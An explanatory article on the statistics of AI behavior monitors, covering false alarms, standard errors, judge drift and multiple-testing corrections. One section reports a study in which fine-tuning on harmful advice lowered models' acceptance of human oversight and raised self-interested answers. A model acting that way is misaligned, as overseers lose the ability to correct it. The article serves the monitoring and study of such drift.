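# Avoiding false alarms when flagging notable changes in AI model behavior

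## Why the largest movement is often noise

A behavior monitor repeatedly puts the same questions to AI models and records how the answers change. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A monitor can track how often a model refuses requests, which way its political answers lean, or how often it gets facts wrong. For instance, Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI quizzes chatbots every day and charts the political leaning of their answers.

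*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger example, AI Watchman. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, each frozen at one version so that the text can't change between rounds. About every two weeks, a program asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat each page. The program searches the replies for stock refusal phrases, calculates the share of refusals in each of 52 categories, and adds a point to each line of a public chart. AI Watchman follows five systems (DeepSeek's model counts twice, once in English and once in Chinese), so there are 260 lines, and readers are likely to look first at one that jumped.

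Some monitors select the largest scores by design. In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had models explain news stories to 42 kinds of reader (a Catholic, a student, a rural American) and measured how much the explanations differed. This gives 84 scores per article for each model, or up to 1,932 per article across 23 models. The highest scores go to human reviewers. These scores compare readers rather than dates, but picking the top of a long list works the same way in both cases.

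A *combination* is one model, one prompt set and one metric, tracked as a single number. A *wave* is one round of questioning that covers every combination once. A *shift* is the difference in a combination's number between two waves, including noise. A *real change* is a difference in the model's underlying behavior, which would still appear with unlimited data. A *false alarm* is a shift that a monitor reports as a change when there was no real change.

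### The case for monitoring

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that the world needs many more of these systems. Metaxa is one of AI Watchman's creators. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published the article in August but takes no position on it.

The paper first cites a March 2026 poll to show AI's reach, in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get the news at least occasionally. It then explains why the usual kind of study, an audit at a single date, works poorly for language models. Models are dynamic, because companies adjust them between announced releases and their answers also vary at random. They are ephemeral, so nobody can put a new question to last year's chatbot. They are embedded in larger products, whose filters and other software alter the output, and they are increasingly personalized to each user.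 Ephemerality seems the hardest problem to get around, because if nobody asked a model about voting rules in the month before an election, no later study can recover what it would have answered.

Companies that build products on other companies' models have a more practical reason to watch for changes in model behavior. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that a provider can update a model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address that customers' software calls. A customer's product may then start refusing requests or garbling its output even though the customer changed nothing.

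All this supports keeping the record more than it supports believing any particular jump in it. Metaxa and Engler cite rises in refusals about Israel and about abortion that AI Watchman recorded in 2025, and they caution that such data points cannot prove what caused the rises. But before looking for a cause, we need to know whether the behavior changed at all.

### How much movement chance produces

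Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 20% of the time. Given 200 such requests, it will refuse about 40, though rarely exactly 40. It might refuse 37 in one wave and 46 in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. Statisticians use the term *sampling error* for the difference between the result from a limited number of answers and the result that unlimited answers would give.

The *standard error* is the typical size of that gap. For a rate p and n answers it is √(p(1−p)/n), so here it is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A shift compares two such rates, and both vary by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the rule for combining their standard errors, which is to square them, add the squares, and take the square root. Two standard errors of 2.8 points combine to 4.0 points. Wang also illustrates how easily people forget this.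 One model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each score has a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 2 is very weak evidence of which model is better.

Dividing a shift by its standard error gives a *z-score*. With a standard error of 4 points, a 10-point shift has a z-score of 2.5. Statisticians judge whether that is large by starting from a *null hypothesis*, here the assumption that the model's behavior did not change. The *p-value* is the chance, under that assumption, of a shift at least as large as the one observed. A z-score beyond 1 in either direction occurs by chance 32% of the time, one beyond 1.96 occurs 5% of the time, and one beyond 5 occurs less than once in a million. Results with a p-value below 5% are conventionally called "statistically significant". *Beyond the Mean* (2026) proposes the same threshold for comparing versions of a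 model, borrowing it from clinical psychologists, who use it to decide whether a patient's score has really changed.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives an example of why the bar is useful. A study reports that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. Someone could truthfully write that misalignment more than doubled, whatever the sample size, but the evidence for a real change depends on how many answers are behind each figure. With 1,000 answers before and 1,000 after, the standard error is about 0.36 points, the z-score is 1.4 and the p-value is about 0.16, which is unremarkable. With 10,000 each, the z-score is 4.4 and chance is a very poor explanation.

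The calculation of a p-value assumes that nothing changed, so the result cannot be the probability that nothing changed. A shift with a p-value of 0.002 can have an over 50% chance of being noise, not the 0.2% that the p-value might suggest, as the following example shows.

### Four hundred combinations with nothing going on

A hypothetical monitor covers 8 models, 10 prompt sets and 5 metrics, which makes 400 combinations. Each metric is a rate near 20%, and each combination gets 200 answers per wave, for example from ten prompts with twenty repeats each. This is fairly careful, since Metaxa and Engler recommend fifteen to twenty-five repeats per prompt, and Dai and colleagues could run only one per wave. With 200 answers per wave, the shift in a rate from one wave to the next has a standard error of about 4 points.

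For simplicity, the example treats the 400 combinations as independent, although metrics that score the same answers tend to move together. The 4-point figure is also approximate, because using the same prompts in both waves removes some of the noise, while other sources of variation add to it.

Even if the underlying behavior doesn't change between two waves, each combination still has a 5% chance of passing the 5% test, so about 20 of the 400 will pass. These will be shifts of roughly 8 points or more, some up and some down, and each will be a false alarm if the monitor reports it.

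The largest of the 400 shifts will be bigger still. For a single unchanged combination, the chance that its z-score stays within x of zero is 2Φ(x) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. The chance that all 400 stay within x is (2Φ(x) − 1)^400, which equals one half when x is 3.13. The largest shift in a wave where nothing happened is therefore typically about 3.13 × 4, or 12.5 points. It falls between 10.7 and 15.3 points nine times in ten, and it exceeds 10 points in 99 waves out of 100.

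A model's refusal rate on some topic has risen from 20% to over 32% in two weeks, and a statistician who tests that combination of model and topic alone gets a p-value of about 0.002. The arithmetic is correct, but the p-value assumes that the combination was chosen before anyone saw the data, and this one was chosen because its refusal rate moved.

When nothing has really changed, the largest shift a monitor finds grows with the number of combinations it checks. The typical shift for one combination is 2.7 points. The largest shift is typically 7.3 points among ten combinations, 10.8 among a hundred, and about 15 among four thousand. Adding models, topics and metrics makes a monitor more informative, but it also increases the largest shift that noise alone produces.

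Statisticians call the general problem selective inference. Schifano (2021), in *Paper of the Month*, summarizes it as statistical inference focused on findings that turned out to be of interest only after someone had looked at the data. Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, calls it the "silent killer of replicability", meaning that it is a major reason why published findings fail to hold up when other scientists repeat the work. Sorting results into a ranked list makes this kind of selection automatically, without any dishonesty.

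*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested how often repeated analysis produces false findings. It used experiments with no true effect, so any significant finding had to be false. AI analysts had ten rounds to look for a better way of adjusting the data, and they could see the result of each attempt. Across eleven LLMs, the share of experiments with a false finding rose from the expected 5% to between 9.6% and 12.5%. Ten independent analyses would have raised it to 40%. The rise was probably smaller because ten analyses of one data set mostly agree with each other. A monitor that compares different models on different prompts gets much less protection from this agreement.

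### How often the headline is noise

Sometimes models do change, and then the largest shift may well be real. To estimate how often it is, suppose that k of the 400 combinations really rose by 10 points and the other 400 − k did not change.

A real rise of 10 points is 2.5 standard errors, so the z-scores of the risen combinations scatter around 2.5 instead of 0. The chance that all k of them come out below x is Φ(x − 2.5)^k. The chance that all the unchanged ones stay within x of zero is (2Φ(x) − 1)^(400 − k). For a real change to take first place, the largest of the real ones has to land at some value x while every unchanged combination stays within it. Adding up over all possible values of x gives the chance of that happening, and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that noise comes first:

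P(top shift is noise) = 1 − ∫ (2Φ(x) − 1)^(400 − k) d[Φ(x − 2.5)^k]

(The formula keeps the standard error at 4 points for the risen combinations. At a rate of 30% it would be 4.3, which makes little difference.)

| Combinations that really rose by 10 points | Chance that the largest shift is noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 3% |

In the row for a single real change, that change is ten points, a 50% increase in refusals. Tested alone, it would be significant at the 5% level about 70% of the time. But in the full scan, an unchanged combination shows a larger movement in roughly three waves out of four. The largest movement among the 399 unchanged combinations is typically about 12.5 points, so the real change usually ranks first only if noise happens to enlarge it. When twenty combinations have really changed, noise is almost certain to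 enlarge at least one of them enough.

The size of the real changes matters as well as their number. The largest movement is noise only about 22% of the time when there is one real rise of 16 points, but 54% of the time when there are twenty real rises of 5 points each.

How often a headline shift is an artifact of selection depends on k, the amount of real change, which the people who run the monitor don't know. With the same monitor and the same test, it can be nearly always or hardly ever.

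The number of significant shifts in the list gives only a rough estimate of how many changes are real. With no real changes, about 20 shifts pass the 5% test, give or take about 4. With five real changes, the expected number is about 23, which is too close to 20 to distinguish in a single wave, even though the chance that the headline shift is noise has dropped from 100% to 26%. With twenty real changes, the count rises to about 33, which is noticeably higher. A count well above 20 is therefore decent evidence that something changed, but a count near 20 is consistent with either no real changes or a few.

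Outside knowledge also helps in judging whether a large shift is real. If a company has just replaced a model with a new version, many combinations have probably moved, and the largest shifts deserve some trust. The same 13-point shift deserves much less trust in a two-week period with no announced update. This makes unannounced changes harder to catch, since outside knowledge gives them the least support.

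More data would help most. With 800 answers per combination instead of 200, the standard error halves to 2 points, and noise produces a larger shift than a single real 10-point rise only about 4% of the time, down from 74%. More data is expensive, though. Dai and colleagues paid between $150 and $210 to run their pages through GPT-5 once, and they estimate that repeating queries to get proper error bounds could easily multiply their costs a hundredfold. More answers also don't reduce the number of false alarms further down the list. If nothing has changed, about 20 of the 400 shifts still pass the 5% test, though they are half the size.

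### Three separate questions

Asking whether a monitor's results are reliable is too vague, as the wave with twenty real rises shows.

Is the top movement real? In that wave, almost certainly: the chance that it is noise is 3%.

Of the 380 combinations that did not change, about 19 pass the 5% test by luck. Of the 20 that really rose, about 14 pass and the other 6 are missed. A report that listed every significant shift would therefore contain about 33 entries, more than half of them false alarms.

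The largest shift in such a wave typically measures about 17 points when the real rise is 10, because chance has usually inflated the measurement of whichever combination ranks first.

One wave can therefore have a trustworthy headline, a list of mostly false alarms and an exaggerated estimate of the change's size. The *global p-value* tests the headline by giving the probability that a scan of all 400 would produce a shift at least as large by chance. For the list, analysts can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the changes reported. The usual remedy for the exaggerated size is *shrinkage*, which pulls noisy estimates toward a common value. *Inference after selection with the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini, 2020), a talk to physicists at CERN, similarly distinguishes methods that protect every conclusion at once, methods that control errors on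 average over the selected findings, and methods that take the selection itself into account. All of these methods depend on knowing the standard error, and the 4-point standard error in this example came from a formula that leaves out several ways an unchanged model can appear to move.

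## How much an unchanged model appears to move

The formula behind the 4-point standard error depends on three assumptions that don't quite hold in practice: the 200 answers in a wave are independent draws, they are all labeled correctly, and the system works the same way every day.

The formula does cover the randomness of the answers themselves. An LLM writes one word fragment (a *token*) at a time, picking each at random from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using temperature zero to remove noise. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to 1, for an average of 67%. At temperature zero, the model would get a question right every time if that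 chance is above one half and wrong every time otherwise, so the average would rise to 75% and the monitor would be tracking a different behavior. Temperature zero could also exaggerate tiny changes. For example, a model whose chance of refusing a prompt goes from 49% to 51% might appear to go from never refusing to always refusing.

Even at temperature zero, a model's answers are not fully repeatable. According to Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), the same input can produce different outputs depending on the hardware, how the server batches requests, and the behavior of the API (the interface through which programs call the model). Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites an experiment in which such differences moved results by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

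Ordinary server failures can also make an unchanged model appear to change. When the research group Epoch AI ran several open models on a science test through different hosting companies, some hosts returned error messages and others returned empty or cut-off replies. Epoch AI counted errors as failed answers, so a temporary fault at a host could lower a model's score. A refusal monitor has the same problem, because an empty reply is neither a refusal nor an answer, so it helps to count such replies separately.

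### The choice of questions

A refusal rate also depends on which requests the monitor includes. Wang calls this *data noise*, and calls the randomness of the answers *prediction noise*. Their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

total variance = variance of the questions' own rates + average variance of the answers within a question

Suppose a monitor sends a model ten prompts about one topic, twenty times each. The model refuses two of the prompts 70% of the time, three of them 20% of the time, and the other five never, so its average refusal rate is 20%. The variance between the ten rates is 0.07. The variance within a prompt that the model refuses at rate p is p(1−p), which averages 0.09 across the ten prompts. The total is 0.16, the same as applying p(1−p) to the average rate (0.2 × 0.8).

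The simple formula then wrongly divides the whole 0.16 by 200. The 200 answers come from only ten prompts, so the 0.07 that comes from differences between prompts should be divided by ten. As an estimate of how often the model refuses requests on this topic in general, the rate has a standard error of √(0.07/10 + 0.09/200), or 8.6 points instead of 2.8. Asking a hundred prompts twice each would reduce it to 3.4 points with the same number of answers.

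A monitor can avoid most of this apparent movement by using the same prompts in both waves. An unchanged model shows a behavior at the same underlying rate on each prompt, so differences between prompts cancel out and only the randomness of the answers remains.

| What the monitor asks | Standard error of the shift when nothing changed |
|---|---|
| Ten new prompts each wave, 20 answers each | 12.2 points |
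| 200 new prompts each wave, one answer each | 4.0 points |
| The same ten prompts in both waves, 20 answers each | 3.0 points |

Statisticians call this *pairing*. Here it reduces the noise without extra queries, so a standard error of 4 points is too large for a monitor with fixed prompts and no other source of noise. If the true standard error is 3 points, a 5% test that uses it would detect a real 10-point rise about 91% of the time, compared with about 76% if the monitor kept using 4 points.

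Pairing helps less when the two models differ, since they don't find exactly the same questions hard. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that each solve about half the problems must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Also averaging many answers per problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps so much because prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise left after pairing, across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. All of these tests have right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for refusals or political leanings.

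A paired result describes only the prompts in the set. Suppose a small update raises refusals on some prompts and lowers them on others, with no net effect across the topic. A fixed set of ten prompts may happen to include more where refusals rose than where they fell. The shift would be real for those ten prompts and would persist however many more answers the monitor collected for them, but a headline saying that refusals rose across the whole topic would be wrong.

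To support a claim about the topic, an analyst has to count prompts rather than answers as the independent pieces of evidence. Miller gives a *clustered standard error* for paired data, which can be written as

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

Here d_ic is the change in answer i to prompt c, d̄ is the average change, and n is the number of paired answers. The formula adds up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them, so twenty answers to one prompt that all move together count as roughly one observation. The same formula works for paraphrases if each group of them is treated as one cluster. Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times the simple one on a set of math problems translated into several languages.

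Ten prompts is a small sample even for this method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual bell-curve methods can greatly understate uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred data points. For ten clusters, the standard small-sample correction raises the 5% cutoff from 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now handles paired and clustered comparisons, so the calculation is no longer much of an obstacle.

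### The judge

Many monitors use an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels other models' answers. Suppose a judge labels 90% of refusals correctly and mislabels 5% of other answers as refusals. A true refusal rate of 20% is then measured as 22%. As long as the judge stays the same, the extra 2 points appear in both waves and cancel. But the judge's errors also shrink real changes, so a rise of 10 points is measured as 8.5.

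Now suppose the company behind the judge updates it, so that it recognizes 95% of refusals but mislabels 10% of other answers. The judge now reports a true refusal rate of 20% as 27%. Every combination with a true rate near 20% appears to rise by 5 points in the same wave, although none of the monitored models has changed. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) treats the labeling model as one part of a measurement set-up that also includes the guidelines, the prompt and the human labels used for comparison. Replacing any part can change the result. A monitor can guard against this by storing old answers and having the current judge relabel a sample of them in every wave. The answers are fixed, so a systematic change in their labels must come from the judge.

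Messing measured how much the choice of judge matters. Three judge models labeled 141 answers from a safety test as safe or unsafe, eight times with each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. In the April version of the paper, disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions accounted for 4%. Most answers were clearly safe, and a few borderline answers caused most of the disagreement.

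Messing finds more broadly that ordinary standard errors leave out most of this variation. Kaplan summarizes them as typically 40 to 60% too small. In the April version, the shortfall is 43% for the safety test and 57% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Collecting more data can make the problem worse. Messing also tested judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With 2,000 votes' worth of comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around that one judge's opinion.

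These percentages describe how far a score might be from what other judges and wordings would give. They don't translate directly into errors in a shift, because a monitor that keeps its judge and wording fixed has much the same offset in each wave. Most of that offset cancels when waves are compared. If the judge changes between waves, the offset can change too, and that change can look like a shift in the model.

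### Asking the same model twice

A *null test* measures noise more directly than a formula does, by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. That can include noise from sources that nobody thought to put in a formula.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. On 1,506 opinion-survey questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. To measure how much of this was random, the researchers ran each version twice. The March version gave different answers in the two runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version did so on 7.0%. Randomness therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

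The June version was also two and a half times as inconsistent as the March one, so a noise estimate from one version may not apply to the next. An overall rate changes much less than individual answers, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 7% of 1,506 yes-or-no answers flipped at random, the overall share of yes answers would typically change by about 0.7 percentage points.

The study became famous for a different result. In its first version, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, saw no evidence of that. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they pointed out that all 500 numbers were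 prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, even though neither could tell the difference. They argued that the March version was nearly always guessing "prime" and the June version "composite". The software developer Willison (2023) was also skeptical and thought users were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

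Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. On this version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The critics were right about the June model, which called almost every number composite. But the March model got most numbers of both kinds right, so it was not just guessing. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March model supplied and the June model skipped. Without that request, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Most of the drop seems to reflect a change in how GPT-4 responded to an instruction, which is a real change in behavior but weak evidence of lost mathematical ability.

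The study's programming result depended even more on the metric. The share of GPT-4's solutions that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, an unpaired test gives a z-score of about 5 for the fall and about 1.9 for the rise. The formatting change was probably not due to chance, but the improvement in the code itself falls just short of statistical significance.

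### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan made the null test part of a full measuring procedure and tested it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure uses *stems*, each a question about one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Thirty stems covered self-interest (whether the model declines resources or power that its task doesn't require) and thirty covered acceptance of human oversight. Another model wrote six paraphrases of each stem. Kaplan also tested refusals with 35 harmful requests, which were not paraphrased. A separate LLM judged whether each reply was "aligned", meaning it showed the desired behavior.

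Each model version answered every question twice. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the average signed difference was 0.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero once for oversight and never for harmful requests.

A procedure that always reported "no difference" would pass this test too, so Kaplan also created changes of known strength by further training each model on 6,000 medical questions, with harmful advice making up anywhere from none to all of the answers. Kaplan compared each model with a copy trained only on correct advice, because any extra training can alter behavior.

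Qwen can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning off, its aligned rate on self-interest fell as the harmful share grew. The fall was 4.7 points at 25% harmful, too small to distinguish from noise, then 15 points at 50%, 30 points at 75% and 43 points at 100%. With reasoning on, there was no detectable change up to 75% harmful, and the fall at 100% was 12 points. A monitor therefore needs to record the reasoning setting, because answers could shift if a provider shortened the reasoning without notice, even if the model's weights had not changed.

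The smallest shift that the procedure would catch 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, that shift was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned, because its aligned rate was near 95% and left little room for variation. It was 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen without reasoning, and 8 to 11 for Llama. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest shift was 11 to 23 points. In the running example, the standard error is 4 points, so the smallest shift is about 11 points for a combination tested on its own.

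Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, which accounted for 73 to 96% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons. The judge's inconsistency accounted for 2 to 16%, and when it relabeled 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Kaplan concludes that adding questions improves precision more than a better judge would. Kaplan checked whether one judge agreed with itself, while Messing checked whether different judges agreed with each other, which is why their results seem to conflict. A monitor that keeps one judge is closer to Kaplan's case. Treating paraphrases as independent would have understated the standard error, because in some comparisons their correlation tripled the variance, which makes the standard error 1.7 times as large.

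A single overall score can miss changes in individual dimensions of behavior, as it did in Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven dimensions with 47 stems. After fully harmful training, the overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so there was no detectable overall change. But self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight acceptance by about 16, although the second fall was borderline. If two dimensions fall that far and the other five don't change, the average falls by only about 5 points, which a run of this size could easily miss. When Kaplan retested self-interest with new stems, the score fell by 12 points. Tracking dimensions separately makes such changes visible, but it also adds more combinations to scan.

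Comparing two samples taken close together on one server can still miss noise that arises between waves. Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The cause is unclear. One gap of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so the labeling of ambiguous answers may have mattered more than the server.

Noise of this kind affects a whole wave at once, so collecting more answers in that wave doesn't reduce it. If it adds an independent error with a standard error of 2 points to each wave, the running example's standard error rises from 4 points to 4.9. Quadrupling the answers then reduces it only to 3.5 points, while the simple formula gives 2. To detect such noise, a monitor can repeat the null test across days. It can also include an open model whose weights it controls, since any apparent change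 in that model has to come from the measurement.

### When the standard error is too small

Suppose the running example's monitor reports a standard error of 4 points, but the true figure is 8. The 5% test flags any shift above 7.8 points, which is less than one true standard error, so an unchanged combination is flagged 33% of the time. Among 400 unchanged combinations, that means about 131 false alarms on average instead of 20.

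| How much too small the reported standard error is | Expected false alarms among 400 unchanged combinations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 20 |
| 40% | 96 |
| 50% | 131 |
| 60% | 173 |
| 70% | 223 |

A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. A test that flags one unchanged combination in a thousand should produce 0.4 false alarms per wave, but it produces 40 if the standard error is estimated at half its true size. When the model hasn't changed, the largest shift in a wave is typically 25 points, with a reported p-value below one in a billion.

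A fairly small number of null tests can reveal that a standard error is half the size it should be. In forty comparisons of unchanged models, such a standard error should produce about thirteen significant results, whereas a correct one should produce about two, as it did for Kaplan.

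## Testing the single largest movement

If the standard error really is 4 points and the largest of the 400 shifts in the running example is 14 points, that shift has a z-score of 3.5. A test of that combination alone gives a p-value of about 0.0005. Physicists call this the *local p-value* because it applies to one place chosen in advance. But the monitor picked this combination because its shift was the largest, so the local p-value overstates the evidence.

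Physicists call this problem the *look-elsewhere effect*. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews ways to correct for it. The corrected p-value, called the global p-value, covers the whole scan.

If p is the local p-value and the m combinations are independent, all of them stay under 14 points with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that at least one reaches 14 points is therefore

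global p = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.000465 and m = 400, the global p-value is 0.17. If nothing had changed, about one wave in six would still have a top shift this large, so a 14-point shift is weak evidence of a change.

As with any p-value, the global p-value of 17% is not the chance that the shift is noise. If exactly one of the 400 combinations really rose by 10 points, a top shift of 14 points in either direction is noise about 71% of the time. If twenty really rose by that much, it is noise about 10% of the time, but the global p-value is 17% in both cases.

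### Setting the bar

Analysts can also use the formula in reverse to find how large a shift must be to have a global p-value of 5%. For 400 independent tests, the Šidák rule gives an exact local p-value threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/400), or about 0.000128, which corresponds to a shift of about 15.3 points.

The *Bonferroni* rule is simpler. It divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.000125 here, and the bar is again about 15.3 points. The rule works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is true whether or not the combinations are independent.

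*Holm's* rule holds the largest shift to the same bar as Bonferroni, so it makes no difference to that result. If the largest shift passes, the analyst compares the p-value of the second largest with 5% divided by 399, the third with 5% divided by 398, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Holm's rule never flags fewer changes than Bonferroni, and it also works under any dependence between tests. It can help noticeably with six tests, where two passes raise the p-value threshold for the next test from 0.0083 to 0.0125. With 400 tests, twenty passes lower the bar by only about 0.05 points.

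All three rules limit the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole scan, but they also make real changes harder to detect. With the 15.3-point threshold, the scan detects a real 10-point rise only about 9% of the time, compared with about 70% for the 5% test alone. More precise measurement recovers much of this loss. If using the same prompts in both waves cuts the standard error to 3 points, the threshold falls to 11.5 points and the scan detects the rise 31% of the time. With a standard error of 2 points, the threshold is 7.7 points and the detection rate is 88%.

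### When combinations move together

The 400 combinations are not fully independent, because the monitor calculates five metrics from each of its 80 sets of answers. If a model happens to give more refusals in one wave, its average answer length probably falls too.

In the extreme case where the five metrics were copies of each other, there would be only 80 separate tests. The global p-value of a 14-point shift would then be about 4%, so the headline result would be significant at the 5% level after all. The *effective number of tests* is the number of independent tests that would give the same global p-value as the actual tests. A 14-point shift is significant at the 5% level only if this number is below about 110.

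| Correlation among the five metrics | Effective number of tests | Global p-value of a 14-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 17% |
| 0.5 | about 375 | 16% |
| 0.9 | about 220 | 10% |
| 1 | 80 | 4% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes little difference, because extreme values of moderately correlated metrics rarely coincide. When one unchanged metric shifts by 14 points by chance, a second one with a correlation of 0.5 does the same only about 3% of the time, compared with about 40% for a correlation of 0.9. Grosso and colleagues warn that Bonferroni is needlessly strict for correlated tests, but for shifts this large it loses little unless the correlation is very strong. Smaller shifts overlap more often, so the effective number of independent metrics depends on the size of the shift.

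Related models are a less obvious source of dependence. Two versions of the same model may behave almost identically, but if the monitor samples their answers separately and keeps the prompts fixed, the random parts of their shifts are still independent. Their noise becomes correlated when they share something that varies between waves, such as a new draw of prompts, a judge or a server. (Their real changes may well coincide, for instance when a company updates its safety policy for all its models, but that doesn't affect the global p-value.)

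### Shuffling the waves

Estimating all these correlations would be laborious. The *Westfall–Young* method, named after two statisticians, avoids it by using the monitor's own answers to simulate waves in which nothing changed. For a monitor that asks the same questions in both waves, it works like this:

1. Calculate all 400 shifts and note the largest, here 14 points.
2. For each question, toss a coin. On heads, swap the labels of the two waves, so that the old answers count as new and the new ones as old. Do this for every model and metric at once.
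3. Recalculate all 400 shifts from the relabeled answers and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 10,000 times.
5. Find the share of these 10,000 largest shifts that reach 14 points. That share is the global p-value. (Analysts usually add one to both counts, so that the result is never zero.)

About 1,700 of the 10,000 would reach 14 points if the metrics were independent, and about 1,000 would if their correlations were 0.9. Analysts don't need to know the correlations, because every swap preserves them in the answers. When some combinations are noisier than others, analysts should compare z-scores or p-values instead of raw shifts. Otherwise, the noisiest combinations will determine the threshold for all the rest.

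The method depends on swapping only things that would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) states formally that, when no combination has changed, the rearranged data must have the same distribution as the original data. Analysts can therefore swap a model's old and new answers to the same question, but not answers to different questions, since the model may refuse one question 70% of the time and never refuse another. They also have to keep all the metrics for one answer together, because separating them would destroy the correlations that the method is meant to preserve.

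Swapping whole questions treats each question as one piece of evidence, which suits answers that tend to move together. But ten questions allow only 1,024 patterns of swaps, so a two-sided test of a single combination can't give a p-value below 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A monitor that used this test with the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000125 would need at least 14 questions per set to flag anything. Westfall–Young can still reach significance at the 5% level with ten questions, because it compares the largest observed shift with the largest shift from each complete shuffled scan. Analysts could also shuffle individual answers to each question, which allows many more patterns but requires the answers within a wave to be independent.

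Neither kind of shuffling protects against a disturbance that affects a whole wave, such as a change of judge. The old and new labels are then no longer interchangeable, so the global p-value can be small even though no model changed.

Physicists once did something similar by eye. Grosso and colleagues recount a story from the physicist Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real chart among a hundred that a computer had simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked out two simulated charts as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

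### Searching a continuous range

Some scans search a continuous range rather than run a list of separate tests. When physicists look for a new particle of unknown mass, it could appear as a bump anywhere in the range of possible masses. Neighboring masses give almost the same result, so it makes no sense to count each one as a separate test. A similar problem arises when a monitor searches a long record for the date a model's behavior changed.

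The *trials factor* is the global p-value divided by the local one. In the running example it is about 365, a little under the number of combinations. For a continuous search, physicists can find it by simulating many data sets that contain no particle and recording the largest bump in each, but checking a very rare result this way takes about ten million simulations. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) offers a shortcut that avoids running so many.

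The shortcut needs only about a hundred. In each simulation, the physicist slides the assumed mass along the range, plots the squared z-score, and counts how often the curve rises through a low level. Gross and Vitells used a level of 0.5 and found an average of 4.34 crossings. High crossings are too rare to count, but earlier work by the statistician R. B. Davies gives the rate at which crossings become rarer as the level rises. For a bump with one unknown strength, this leads to

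global p ≈ local p + N₀ · e^(−(z² − 0.5)/2)

where N₀ is the average number of crossings at the low level. With a z-score of 3.5, the local p-value of 0.0005 becomes a global one of about 0.013, for a trials factor of 27.

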